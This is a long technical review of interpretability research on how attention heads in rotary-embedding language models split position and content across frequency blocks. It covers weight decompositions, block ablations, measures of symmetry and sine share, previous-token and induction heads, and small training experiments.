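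The method uses only the subcomponents' weights, but finding the subcomponents takes a great deal of data. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 13 billion tokens in total, a quarter of what the model itself was trained on. Going by its listed dimensions, the auxiliary network that estimates causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model.

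Which weights the analysis includes depends on the data. The 15 query subcomponents in regular use in layer 1 cover at most 15 of the 768 stream directions that the layer's query matrix could read. Ignoring the rest helps exclude weights that don't affect the output, which a singular value decomposition of M_τ can't separate from weights that do. But other subcomponents could matter on text unlike The Pile, and the curves for layer 1 would then be incomplete.

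The subcomponents also depend on the random seed used in training. When Bushnaq and colleagues retrained with different seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.52 for the reading directions. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.13, so the agreement is real but only moderate. The seed changes how M_τ is divided into curves, but not M_τ itself. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have several equally faithful decompositions. Checking whether every run produces a pair with the same curve as 316–329 would be a direct test of the claims about offsets.

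The finding that one pair produces recent-token attention in several heads is weaker evidence for a single shared mechanism than it appears. The training separates mechanisms by the tokens on which they matter, and attention to recent tokens matters on almost all of them. In the discussion under *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a member of the team acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in a layer if all of them were active at every position. For example, if one head always attended one token back and another always attended two tokens back, the decomposition could represent both with one pair, whose curve would peak at offset 1 in the first head and offset 2 in the second.

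With all subcomponents kept, the decomposed model's loss on new text was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original, so the sum over pairs is very close to the true M_τ. With only the causally important ones kept at each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12 percent of its training. After 20 steps of an adversarial search for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original model's outputs (0 for identical predictions) was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.

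### The cost of more offsets and more subcomponents

The number of values to compute is the product of the numbers of query subcomponents, key subcomponents, heads and offsets. For layer 1 and all 512 offsets, that is 15 × 48 × 6 × 512, or about 2.2 million values. Each comes from a dot product in 128 dimensions, so a laptop can compute them all almost instantly.

The number of values per curve grows in proportion to the number of offsets, so a context of 131,072 tokens would need 256 times as many. Software doesn't have to store them all, because each curve is a sum of 64 waves, one per frequency block. The curve can be stored as 128 numbers at any context length, and software can compute any part of it on demand.

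Subcomponents are the greater problem, because doubling the number on both sides quadruples the number of pairs. Layer 1 is also the easiest case, with 848 subcomponents in regular use across all its matrices, compared with between 1,943 and 3,709 in the other layers. If a layer used all 512 query and 512 key subcomponents that the decomposition allowed for, its six heads would have about 1.6 million curves instead of 4,320. Computing them would still be feasible, but even in layer 1, Bushnaq and colleagues explained only a handful of pairs, and they had to examine prompts to find out what each curve meant.

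## Which frequencies carry position and which carry content

Some of the curves that Bushnaq and colleagues plotted are almost flat because the weights are in slow blocks, while others change from one offset to the next because the weights are in fast blocks. Several groups have measured which blocks trained models use to match content and which they use to track position. This division determines how well a single matrix can describe a head.

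### Frequency use in Gemma 7B

In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) started from an upper bound on each block's contribution to a score. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so block j can contribute at most |q_j||k_j|, the length of its query pair times the length of its key pair. They ran Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 blocks and a base of 10,000, on ten Shakespeare quotations and averaged these lengths over the 16 heads of each layer.

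In every layer of Gemma, the slow blocks had much longer query and key pairs than the others. The fast blocks stood out mainly in the first and last layers. Italian, Chinese, Python and arithmetic prompts gave very similar results. The value vectors, which Gemma doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so rotation is probably the cause. Llama 3.1 8B also had longer query and key pairs in its slow blocks.

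Shi, Yin and Li (2026) give an algebraic reason to expect this in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*. A head with full-rank W_Q and W_K has a different matrix at every offset, so it can't use all its dimensions to match content in the same way at every distance. A head that matches content in even approximately the same way at every distance must leave its faster blocks nearly empty and work with fewer dimensions.

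Two heads in Gemma's first layer use the fast blocks much more than the rest. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, regardless of what the tokens are. Barbero and colleagues found that heavy use of the fastest blocks was a consistent sign of such positional heads.

### Building a positional head from a fast block

Barbero and colleagues also prove that rotation makes these heads possible. Give every token the same pre-rotation query pair ψ, and the same key pair, which is ψ turned forward by one step. A block with rate θ then contributes

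|ψ|² cos((τ − 1)θ)

This peaks at offset 1 whatever the tokens are. For any fixed maximum text length, making ψ longer brings the attention on the previous token as close to 100 percent as desired. Without rotation, a single head can't do this from the token vectors alone, because if the same token occurs twice in a row, both copies get the same score and neither can receive more than half of the attention.

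The proof needs only one block, but a real head using one block would need very large vectors. At θ = 1, offset 45 is 44 radians past the peak at offset 1, which is almost exactly seven turns, so the scores at these offsets differ by only 0.016 percent of |ψ|². A difference of 5 would require |ψ|² to be about 32,000. Combining a few fast blocks removes the ambiguity. For example, Gemma's second-fastest block turns 0.93 radians per token and is close to its minimum at offset 45.

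To see how closely Gemma follows the construction, Barbero and colleagues compared its attention scores with the upper bound |q||k| for the whole head, which a score reaches only if the rotated query and key point in the same direction. In one diagonal head (a head that attends to the current token), the scores were 70 to 81 percent of the bound on six of the tokens they list. In the previous-token head, they were 18 to 45 percent. The paper calls the learned mechanism "strikingly similar" to the construction, which is fair for the diagonal head but overstates the similarity for the previous-token head. The previous-token head also has to learn the one-step turn between queries and keys, which may explain its lower scores.

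### Slow blocks over long texts

Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow blocks carry semantic information but argue that the blocks can't do so reliably in texts of unlimited length. Their theorem covers a head with a single block. As the offset grows, the block's angle eventually comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. So in a long enough text, the right token gets a negative score at some distance, and a wrong token gets a positive score at another. Placing the two tokens at those distances makes the head attend to the wrong one. The theorem doesn't specify how long the text has to be.

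One of Gemma's heads allows an estimate. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Fast blocks help detect the apostrophe, and block 118 provides the default. In that block, ordinary tokens have a query pair of about (−4.1, 11.3) and a key pair of about (11.2, −3.5), while the marker's key pair is about (−2.5, 1.3). These numbers determine the block's contribution at every offset:

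| Offset | Start marker as key | Ordinary token as key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 | −85.5 |
| 4,000 | 33.8 | −140.4 |
| 8,000 | 21.1 | −105.8 |
| 12,000 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| 16,000 | −28.0 | 100.7 |

At short distances, the marker's score is about 110 higher than an ordinary token's, or 6.9 higher after division by √256. If nothing else differed, the marker would get about 1,000 times as much attention. The mechanism works throughout Gemma's 8,000-token context but would fail at around 12,000 tokens.

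This channel makes only a quarter turn over the whole context, which is why Barbero and colleagues call it relatively stable, but a quarter turn is enough to reduce the cosine part to almost nothing. At offset 8,000, nearly all of the contribution comes from the sine part, which the zero-offset product M_0 leaves out. M_0 is still a tolerable approximation here because the angle between the query and key pairs puts the peak of each wave near the middle of the context.

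In a further experiment, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with some of the rotations removed. The table gives the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on held-out text from two datasets:

| Blocks without rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.530 | 6.511 |
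| All | 4.859 | 6.643 |

The model evidently works without the slowest rotations at this length. But the improvement from removing them is tiny, and on Wikipedia, removing the fastest quarter did no harm either. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can work without some rotations than that fast and slow blocks serve different functions.

### Scoring each block as positional or symbolic

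The length of a block's query and key pairs limits how much the block can contribute, but doesn't show whether the block carries position or content. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) distinguish positional from symbolic behaviour by moving tokens around. A head acts positionally on a text if the score at each place stays the same when the earlier tokens trade places, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. They prove that the variance of a head's scores is at most the average squared departure from positional behaviour plus the average squared departure from symbolic behaviour, so a head can be both perfectly positional and perfectly symbolic only if all its scores are equal.

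The test for real models uses a list of 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the names. It swaps two statements at a time and records the head's average attention to each of the two places before and after the swap. If the places get 0.08 and 0.01 before the swap, a purely positional head still gives them 0.08 and 0.01 afterwards, while a purely symbolic head gives them 0.01 and 0.08.

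The positional score is the cosine similarity between the new pair of numbers and the old pair, and the symbolic score is the same measure with the old pair in reverse order. In the example, the symbolic head has a symbolic score of 1 and a positional score of about 0.25. Both scores average over many swaps, with more weight on swaps between places that received very different amounts of attention.

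A rotary head's score is a sum over blocks, so Urrutia and colleagues also treated each block as a two-dimensional head with one frequency and its own softmax. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads of 128 blocks each, this gives 26,624 small heads. Throughout the model, slow blocks were mostly symbolic and moderately fast blocks were mostly positional. The fastest blocks often scored high on both measures, which means they spread attention almost evenly. Whole heads tended to be positional in early layers and symbolic in late layers.

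The even attention in the fastest blocks seems to contradict the finding that positional heads rely on them. Averaging attention over each statement may partly explain this. A statement is about six tokens long, and the fastest block makes a full turn in 6.28 tokens, so the average hides most of that block's variation with position. The test also can't detect a preference for one token within a statement.

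The scores also depend on the text. The heads were mostly symbolic when the question was about a name near the start of the list, and they became more positional as the name moved towards the end. The same weights can therefore produce both kinds of behaviour.

To test cause and effect, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single head and chose its rotation rates. With one block, the head learned to fetch the symbol at a given position only if the block rotated fairly fast, and to find the entry matching a given symbol only if it rotated slowly. Finding the last occurrence of a symbol requires both abilities. One block was not enough at any rate, but two blocks were enough when one was unrotated and the other did not rotate too fast.

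When the block rotated somewhat too fast for the matching task, accuracy was highest for answers in the middle of the text. The theoretical version of the head explains this result, because it aligns matching queries and keys at the middle of the text, which halves the largest angle by which rotation can separate them. Block 118 of Gemma's apostrophe head has much the same arrangement.

### Removing a block, or only its rotation

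Shi and colleagues measured each block's effect on attention in Qwen3-4B. They used 100 book excerpts of up to 32,768 tokens and made two changes to one block at a time:

- **Removing the block.** They subtracted its contribution from all the scores, recomputed the softmax and measured how much the attention pattern changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Removing only the rotation.** They kept the block's queries and keys but calculated its contribution as if every offset were zero.

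The second change replaces cos(τθ_j)S_j − sin(τθ_j)T_j with S_j. It therefore tests directly whether M_0 is good enough for that block.

Retrieval heads, which attend strongly to the passage that answers a question, depended mainly on the slowest blocks, and removing only the rotation there had little effect. Other heads depended on a band of intermediate blocks and on the faster ones, where the rotation also mattered. Many heads showed a mix of the two patterns.

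To find out what determines the band's location, Shi and colleagues trained three small models with different bases and training lengths:

| Base | Training length | Blocks in the band (of 32) | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,048 | 21–22 | 2,650–3,533 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,048 | 14–15 | 2,650–4,080 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 24 | 6,283 |

The band's period is 1.3 to 2 times the training length in each case. A higher base moves the band to a different block but hardly changes its period. A block in this band makes half to three quarters of a turn over a full-length text, so its angle can roughly indicate a token's position in the text.

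They then removed the rotation from two neighbouring blocks at a time in the first of these models, without retraining it. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks that require finding information in a text:

| Blocks without rotation | Tokens per turn | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.7 |
| 1–2 | 8–11 | 25.4 |
| 17–18 | 838–1,117 | 23.4 |
| 19–20 | 1,490–1,987 | 27.4 |
| 21–22 (the band) | 2,650–3,533 | 21.6 |
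| 23–24 | 4,712–6,283 | 24.9 |
| 25–26 | 8,379–11,174 | 26.4 |
| 29–30 | 26,496–35,333 | 27.6 |

Removing the band's rotation did the most damage, mainly on the three tasks with the longest texts. On one of them, accuracy fell from 17.6 to 2.2 percent. Commonsense questions, which are short, were unaffected. The damage shrinks steadily from the band to the slowest blocks, but the faster blocks show no clear trend, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

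Shi and colleagues also corrected the earlier reading of Gemma 7B. Removing only the rotation had a strong effect up to about block 120, so many of the blocks with long queries and keys are sensitive to position. Query and key lengths couldn't show this because they don't include the angle between the two vectors. Block 118, the supposedly semantic channel of the apostrophe head, is within this range.

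### The high-norm band and the blocks below it

Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found a distinct band of blocks with high query and key norms in all the Gemma, Llama, Qwen3 and Phi-3 models they examined. In a small model they followed through training, the band appeared early and stayed in place.

They explain its location by finding the rate θ at which cos(mθ) varies most over the positions m of a training text of length L. For a very slow block, cos(mθ) hardly changes, and for a very fast one its variance is about 0.5. The variance peaks at about 0.54 when Lθ ≈ 3.66, which corresponds to a period of about 1.7 times the training length. Shi and colleagues also include the sine and get a period of 1.4 times the training length, which fits their small models well.

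The theory is less convincing for large models. For Gemma it predicts block 107, while the average observed band is at block 117. Because periods grow exponentially with the block number, the observed period is about twice the predicted one. In Qwen3 the observed period is more than five times the predicted one. The theory also doesn't explain why the band is so prominent, since the best rate has only 8 percent more variance than any fast block.

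Oka and colleagues then removed the rotation from the slowest blocks of pretrained models, again without retraining, and measured perplexity on texts of 4,096 tokens:

| Model | Average band | Full rotation | Slowest tenth removed | Slowest quarter removed | Slowest half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 117 of 128 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 | over 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54 of 64 | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 |
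| Llama 3 8B | 43 of 64 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 of 64 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 |
| Phi-3 Small | 37 of 64 | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 | over 100 |

They conclude that the blocks that turn more slowly than those in the band are only weakly used. The experiment does not show this, because it removed the rotation but kept the blocks. Over 4,096 tokens, the blocks in the slowest quarter of a head turn at most about 12 degrees in Llama 3 and about 7 degrees in Qwen3, but up to about 235 degrees in Llama 2. Removing a rotation of a few degrees should make little difference, even if the model uses the block heavily.

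At moderate lengths, retrieval heads can do without the rotation of their slow blocks, but they still need the content of those blocks. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) asked models to find a random passphrase in a long text. Zeroing the 32 slowest of the retrieval heads' 128 dimensions reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.18, whereas recall was 0.98 with 32 random dimensions zeroed. The effect had the same direction in all five models Bayram tested this way.

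Phi-3 is a puzzling exception. Oka and colleagues suggest that it depends more on slow rotations because its heads skip many pairs of tokens, but a software problem seems more likely. The slowest tenth of its blocks turn by at most about one degree in this test, which can change a block's contribution by no more than 2 percent of |q_j||k_j|, and extending the removal to the slowest quarter made almost no further difference.

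### When one matrix is nearly right

The same reasoning gives a general error bound for M_0. Turning a vector by an angle φ moves its tip by 2|sin(φ/2)| times its length, which is at most φ times its length. Adding up the blocks gives

|x_mᵀ(M_τ − M_0)x_n| ≤ Σ_j 2|sin(τθ_j/2)| |q_j||k_j| ≤ Σ_j τθ_j |q_j||k_j|

For a single block, the error is thus at most the largest contribution the block can make times the angle τθ_j in radians. At 0.1 radians, the limit is 10 percent of that contribution. The error gets that large only if the query and key pairs are nearly perpendicular, so that the sine part dominates. If they are parallel, the error is 1 − cos(0.1), or 0.5 percent.

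The bound depends heavily on the model's base. The table shows how many blocks of a head turn by no more than 0.1 radians:

| Model | Blocks per head | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 128 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 30 | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 32 | 21 | 10 |

If a Qwen3 head did all its matching in its 21 slowest blocks, M_0 would be nearly right at offsets up to 1,000 tokens. M_c, with c in the middle of that range, would be safer because it halves the largest angle. But even a small relative error can matter when a block's contribution is large. Block 118 of Gemma's apostrophe head can contribute up to 141 in magnitude, or 8.8 after division by √256. A 10% error there would be 0.88, enough to change the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of 2.4.

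At 100,000 tokens, none of these models has a block that stays within 0.1 radians. The middle band is a problem even at ordinary lengths, because its blocks can rotate through most of a full turn within a full-length training text. The approximation also fails for mixed heads. In the apostrophe head, M_0 captures the default attention to the start marker fairly well, but not the fact that an apostrophe matters only at offset 1.

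It is also hard to tell from the weights alone which heads qualify. Barbero, Urrutia, Shi, Oka and their colleagues all took their measurements while running models on text. Bayram tried a weight-only measure, the sum of the absolute values in each row of W_Q. This measure was lower in retrieval heads than in other heads in Qwen2.5, higher in OLMo-2, and not reliably different in two Llama models.

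A measure based on W_Q alone is unreliable because, in a head that doesn't normalise its queries and keys, a block can be scaled up in W_Q and down in W_K by the same factor without changing the attention scores. This rescaling doesn't affect the product ‖W_{Q,j}‖‖W_{K,j}‖, where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. For stream vectors of length one, the product can replace |q_j||k_j| in the error bound, which then depends only on the weights and the rotation rates. However, the resulting bound could be far too pessimistic, because real stream vectors may have only small components in the directions that a fast block reads.

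## Splitting the weights into cosine and sine parts across seven models

Unlike Bayram's row sums of W_Q, the cosine and sine parts S_j and T_j don't depend on the arbitrary scaling between queries and keys. Li Hengyu (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, used these parts and the zero-offset product M_0 to look for signs of a head's function in seven pretrained models. (This is not the Li who wrote the survey of position encodings.)

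GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B learn a vector for each absolute position, and BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi's distance penalty. These four models serve as a comparison group, since M_0 is the query-key matrix of their heads at every distance. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4B rotate a quarter of each head's dimensions, and Llama-3-8B rotates all of them.

### Three measures

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix gives x attending to y the same score as y attending to x, and an antisymmetric matrix gives the two opposite scores. With ‖·‖ now meaning the square root of the sum of squared entries, the measures are:

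- **Antisymmetric share of M_0:** ‖(M_0 − M_0ᵀ)/2‖ / ‖M_0‖. It ranks heads in the reverse order of the symmetry score that Saponati and colleagues used.
- **Imaginary eigenvalue share of M_0:** Σ|Im λ| / Σ|λ|, summed over the eigenvalues λ. A complex pair of eigenvalues means that the matrix rotates some plane of the residual stream, while a real eigenvalue only stretches or reverses a direction.
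- **Sine share:** Σ_j‖T_j‖² / Σ_j(‖S_j‖² + ‖T_j‖²), the fraction of the squared rotary weight that is in the sine parts.

The rotation in the second measure comes from M_0, which leaves out the rotation that rotary embedding applies. Both two-dimensional heads from the earlier example have the identity as M_0, so their antisymmetric and imaginary shares are zero. But their sine shares are 0.50 and 0.89, because only the third measure includes the weights that M_0 lacks.

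### Why random weights are the baseline

An antisymmetric share of 0.70 is not strong evidence that a head treats its two inputs differently, because random weights give almost exactly this value. In a random matrix, the entry in row a and column b is uncorrelated with the entry in row b and column a, so their sum and their difference are equally large on average. The symmetric and antisymmetric parts therefore each have about half the squared size of the matrix, which makes the share about 1/√2, or 0.707. O'Desky proves that for random Gaussian W_Q and W_K of any head dimension, the expected squared share is (N − 1)/(2N), where N is the dimension of the stream.

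The imaginary share has a high baseline too. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix point in all directions of the complex plane about equally often, which would give a share of 2/π, or 0.64. A real matrix of moderate size also has a few purely real eigenvalues, which lower the share slightly. To get a baseline for each GPT-2 head, Li kept the head's singular values and randomised its singular vectors. The average imaginary share of these baselines was 0.608. Of the 144 real heads, 141 differed from their baseline by more than two standard deviations on at least one of the two M_0 measures.

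In each of the 14 models O'Desky examined, 76 to 99 percent of the trained heads were more symmetric than random ones, although the comparison covered the two rotary models only at offset zero. O'Desky also shows that, for algebraic reasons, the symmetric part of almost any head has exactly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, whatever the head has learned. An earlier analysis had mistaken this pattern for a learned one when it found 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest of the symmetric part of a GPT-2 head and connected them with the head's tendency to suppress tokens.

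Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, split the attention scores of 1,776 heads on real text in the same way. They conclude that the symmetric part dominates. In Pythia-410m, the antisymmetric part was typically 0.39 times the size of the symmetric part. But they didn't compare this with the ratio for random weights, which is below one on text because even a random matrix scores two tokens similarly in both directions if their stream vectors are similar. Some of the apparent symmetry could therefore come from the similarity of the vectors.

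### Previous-token heads in the seven models

Li scored each head by how much attention it gives to the previous token, then ranked the five highest-scoring heads against all the model's heads by the imaginary share of M_0. A percentile of 0.89 means 89 percent of the heads have a lower share.

| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile of the top five previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 0.21 |
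| OPT-1.3B | Learned vectors | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | Rotary, 25% | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Rotary, 25% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary, 100% | 0.79 |

The rotary models are all above the others. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so this arrangement would occur by chance with probability 1/35, or 0.029, the smallest p-value possible with these seven models. The separation was also complete with the top one, three or ten heads. Head size doesn't explain the separation, because GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m all have 64-dimensional heads. Training data is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-Neo and Pythia were both trained on The Pile.

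The p-value is calculated as if the two Pythia models were independent, though they share their design and training data. Counting them as one would leave six units and make the smallest possible p-value 1/15, or 0.067. Li says that the main limit is the number of models, and that adding model families would help but adding heads would not.

The strong previous-token heads of the rotary models have an antisymmetric share of about 0.70 and an imaginary share of about 0.61, which are the random values. They rank high because the other heads have moved away from random, to median imaginary shares of 0.40 to 0.45. So the previous-token heads haven't acquired a rotation in M_0. Plausibly, they attend to the previous token through the offset-dependent terms, and training puts little pressure on their M_0 to become organised.

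Heads with learned position vectors can use M_0 itself to find the previous token, by matching each position's vector with that of the position before. Li calls this a symmetric, content-like operation, because neighbouring positions have similar vectors. Strictly, the matching requires a shift, which is a small rotation if the vectors change slowly. A small rotation is nearly symmetric, which is consistent with the low percentiles. BLOOM also fits this explanation, because ALiBi favours recent tokens independently of M_0.

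The same measure fails when correlated with the previous-token score over all heads. After controlling for the antisymmetric share, the correlation was 0.35 in both OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m, even though they are at opposite ends of the table above. Most heads barely attend to the previous token, and small differences among them affect the correlation more than the few heads that attend to it strongly.

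### The sine share and the shuffled placebo

The sine share rises with the previous-token score, as it should if previous-token heads in rotary models work through their sine parts. The rank correlations are 0.53 in Pythia-410m, 0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.50 in Llama-3-8B. In Llama, these heads also had more of their sine weight in the fast blocks, as expected from the measurements by Barbero and Urrutia and their colleagues.

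Li then tested whether the sine parts account for what the imaginary share of M_0 reveals. The test takes the correlation that remains between the imaginary share and the previous-token score after controlling for the antisymmetric share, and checks how much of it disappears when one also controls for the amount and frequency of the sine weight. With the main estimator, 61 percent disappeared in Pythia-410m, 38 percent in Pythia-1.4B and about 98 percent in Llama. An estimator based entirely on ranks gave 47, 10 and 70 percent. (The range of 47 to 61 percent that the paper's introduction gives for partly rotary models covers only the smaller Pythia.)

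In the first of two placebo tests, Li computed a fake sine share for the three models with learned positions by pairing their head dimensions as if the models used rotary embeddings. This share had no significant correlation with the previous-token score, so the procedure doesn't find sine parts everywhere.

The second placebo shuffled the rotated dimensions of the Pythia heads, assigning them to the wrong partners and the wrong frequencies. This leaves M_0 the same but changes every sine part. The shuffled versions still removed 31 to 38 percent of the correlation on average, although shuffling should have ruined the explanation if it depended on specific frequencies. The true pairing did better than the shuffled ones in Pythia-410m (p = 0.039; about one shuffle in 50 did as well), but not significantly better in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.12).

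Much of the explanatory power thus comes simply from how a head's weights differ between the rotated and unrotated dimensions. Li accepts this and advises treating the frequency-level interpretation as tentative. The controls and the imaginary share also come from the same weights, so even a complete overlap wouldn't show that one causes the other.

### Deleting the sine part

The ablation is stronger evidence. Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time, leaving its scores as Σ_j cos(τθ_j)x_mᵀS_jx_n plus any unrotated contribution. The cosines still vary with the offset, whereas Shi and colleagues had set the angle to zero, which removes the sine terms but also fixes the cosines at 1.

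Suppose one block of a previous-token head contributes cos((τ − 1)θ), which peaks at offset 1. This equals cos θ cos(τθ) + sin θ sin(τθ), and the ablation removes the second term. At θ = 1, the contributions at offsets 0, 1 and 2 change from 0.54, 1.00 and 0.54 to 0.54, 0.29 and −0.22, so the block now contributes more to the current token's score than to the previous token's.

Li tried this on every head of the three rotary models and measured the loss on an induction task, where the model has to continue a repeated sequence. The head with the largest effect in each model was:

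| Model | Head | Rank by previous-token score | Induction loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | Layer 5, head 2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Layer 1, head 11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 14, head 26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so Li had predicted that the damage would be greatest for a strong previous-token head. The probability of finding one of the top two in every model by chance is about one in 19 million. This shows that the sine part of these heads matters for the circuit.

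The losses correspond to the typical probability of the correct token falling from 59 to 11 percent in Pythia-410m, from 57 to 33 percent in Pythia-1.4B, and from 74 to 40 percent in Llama. The ablation badly damages the circuit in Pythia-410m and weakens it in the other two models. The paper's abstract goes further and says that the ablation "eliminates induction", but a model with no induction would have to guess a random token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

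The effect is also confined to very few heads. Between 92 and 99 percent of the heads changed the loss by less than 0.01, and other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5 made almost no difference. Li suggests that several heads do the same job and can compensate for one another. The explanation for Llama is less convincing. Li considers Llama's strongest previous-token head, which is in layer 0, too early to supply the induction heads, but in a two-layer model the previous-token head has to be in layer 0 and still supplies them.

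In GPT-2, by comparison, one can remove the symmetric or antisymmetric part of the actual query-key matrix. Removing the symmetric part of each head in turn raised the loss on ordinary text by 2.60 in total, while removing the antisymmetric part raised it by only 0.39. For one induction head, though, removing the antisymmetric part raised the induction loss from 0.21 to 1.77. None of the measures predicted which heads would be sensitive, with correlations all around 0.1 or less.

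### When the pattern appears in training

Pythia's public checkpoints can be used to check whether the pattern appears before or after the behaviour. Li measured 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m. At the start of training, every head was at the random baseline, with a sine share of 0.500 and a median imaginary share of 0.61.

The heads that would become the strongest previous-token heads formed quickly in both models. Between training step 512, after about a billion tokens, and step 1,000, their previous-token score rose from 0.37 to 0.95, and their sine shares rose from the bottom 4 percent of heads to the top 10 percent. Induction appeared in the same period. Sine shares could not have identified these heads earlier, because at step 512 they still ranked near the bottom even though they already showed some previous-token behaviour.

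The large differences between heads came later. From about 4 billion tokens to 300 billion, the median imaginary share fell to 0.395 in one model and 0.453 in the other, while the previous-token heads kept theirs. In a companion paper, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), Li dates the halfway point of this decline in Pythia-410m to 8.4 billion tokens, well after the induction circuit had formed. The sine share of the main previous-token head also rose slightly, to 0.578. This is only modestly above 0.5, but the head ranks high because most others stay close to 0.5 or below it.

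The paper takes its title from this order of events. A head's weights carry a fingerprint of what the head does, and much of it forms after the head has learned to do it.

### Training with one route blocked

An ablation shows what a finished model depends on, but it can't show what the model could have learned instead, so Li trained small models with one part of the weights suppressed. The models had two attention layers, four 32-dimensional heads per layer and no MLP layers. Each training sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, and the rule held 90 percent of the time. The models couldn't memorise the rules, so they had to rely on induction.

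One penalty pushed M_0 towards symmetry and another pushed the sine parts towards zero. The two are separate because M_0 contains no sine parts. Each version ran with five random seeds:

| Position scheme | Constraint | Time until the circuit formed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | None | 600 steps |
| Learned vectors | Symmetric M_0 | 2.9 times as long |
| Rotary | None | 940 steps |
| Rotary | Symmetric M_0 | 1.66 times as long |
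| Rotary | No sine part | About 1.4 times as long |

All versions eventually learned the task. In the rotary models with a symmetric M_0, the previous-token heads had an antisymmetric share of 0.004 to 0.005, so M_0 alone gave almost no indication of direction. But their sine share was 0.52, and their scores varied with the offset in the same way as those of the unconstrained models.

*Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026) warns that using the same matrix for queries and keys makes the scores symmetric, which may limit a model on tasks where order matters. Sharing the matrix is a stricter condition than requiring M_0 to be symmetric. If W_Q = W_K, a component shared by all tokens contributes most at offset 0, as in Wendler's identity case, so the head can't use that component to favour the previous token. Li's heads have separate W_Q and W_K, and their sine parts can move the peak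 to offset 1.

The heads without a sine part also found the previous token. Their blocks can contribute only waves of the form cos(τθ_j), but the amplitudes can be negative, so a sum of these waves can peak at offset 1. For instance, 3 cos(τ/2) − cos τ equals 2.00, 2.09, 2.04 and 1.20 at offsets 0 to 3. Any such sum has an equally high peak at offset −1, the next token, but a causal model never attends there. In this example the peak is only slightly higher than the values beside it, and further blocks would have to suppress later peaks, so it isn't surprising that training took longer to find this kind of solution.

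Part of the delay may come from a loss of rank in the cosine part. If a block's sine part is zero and its cosine part isn't, its query and key pairs must all lie along one line in the plane, so the cosine part has rank one instead of two. The penalty therefore also removes up to half of the dimensions in which the head can match content, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this loss from the effect of losing the sine part.

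Requiring symmetry slowed training most in the models with learned positions, the opposite of what Li had predicted. Without that requirement, these models quickly found an antisymmetric way to match neighbouring positions. This is somewhat at odds with the symmetric profiles of the previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo. Li's explanation is that large models reach the symmetric solution after about a thousand times as much data. This is possible, but the results from the small models don't demonstrate it. The delay also depends on the method. According to Li, training slowed by a factor of only 1.3 in a companion experiment that encouraged the symmetric solution instead of banning the antisymmetric one.

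### Sorting heads by their weights

Li recommends the sine share, or the percentile of the imaginary share, as a way to flag positional heads in rotary models without running them. This is reasonable as a first filter. In Pythia-410m, about 42 of the 384 heads have a higher imaginary share than a typical top-five previous-token head. In Llama, about 215 of the 1,024 heads do. A researcher would still have to test a fifth of Llama's heads to find the typical one, and many of the heads tested would do something else.

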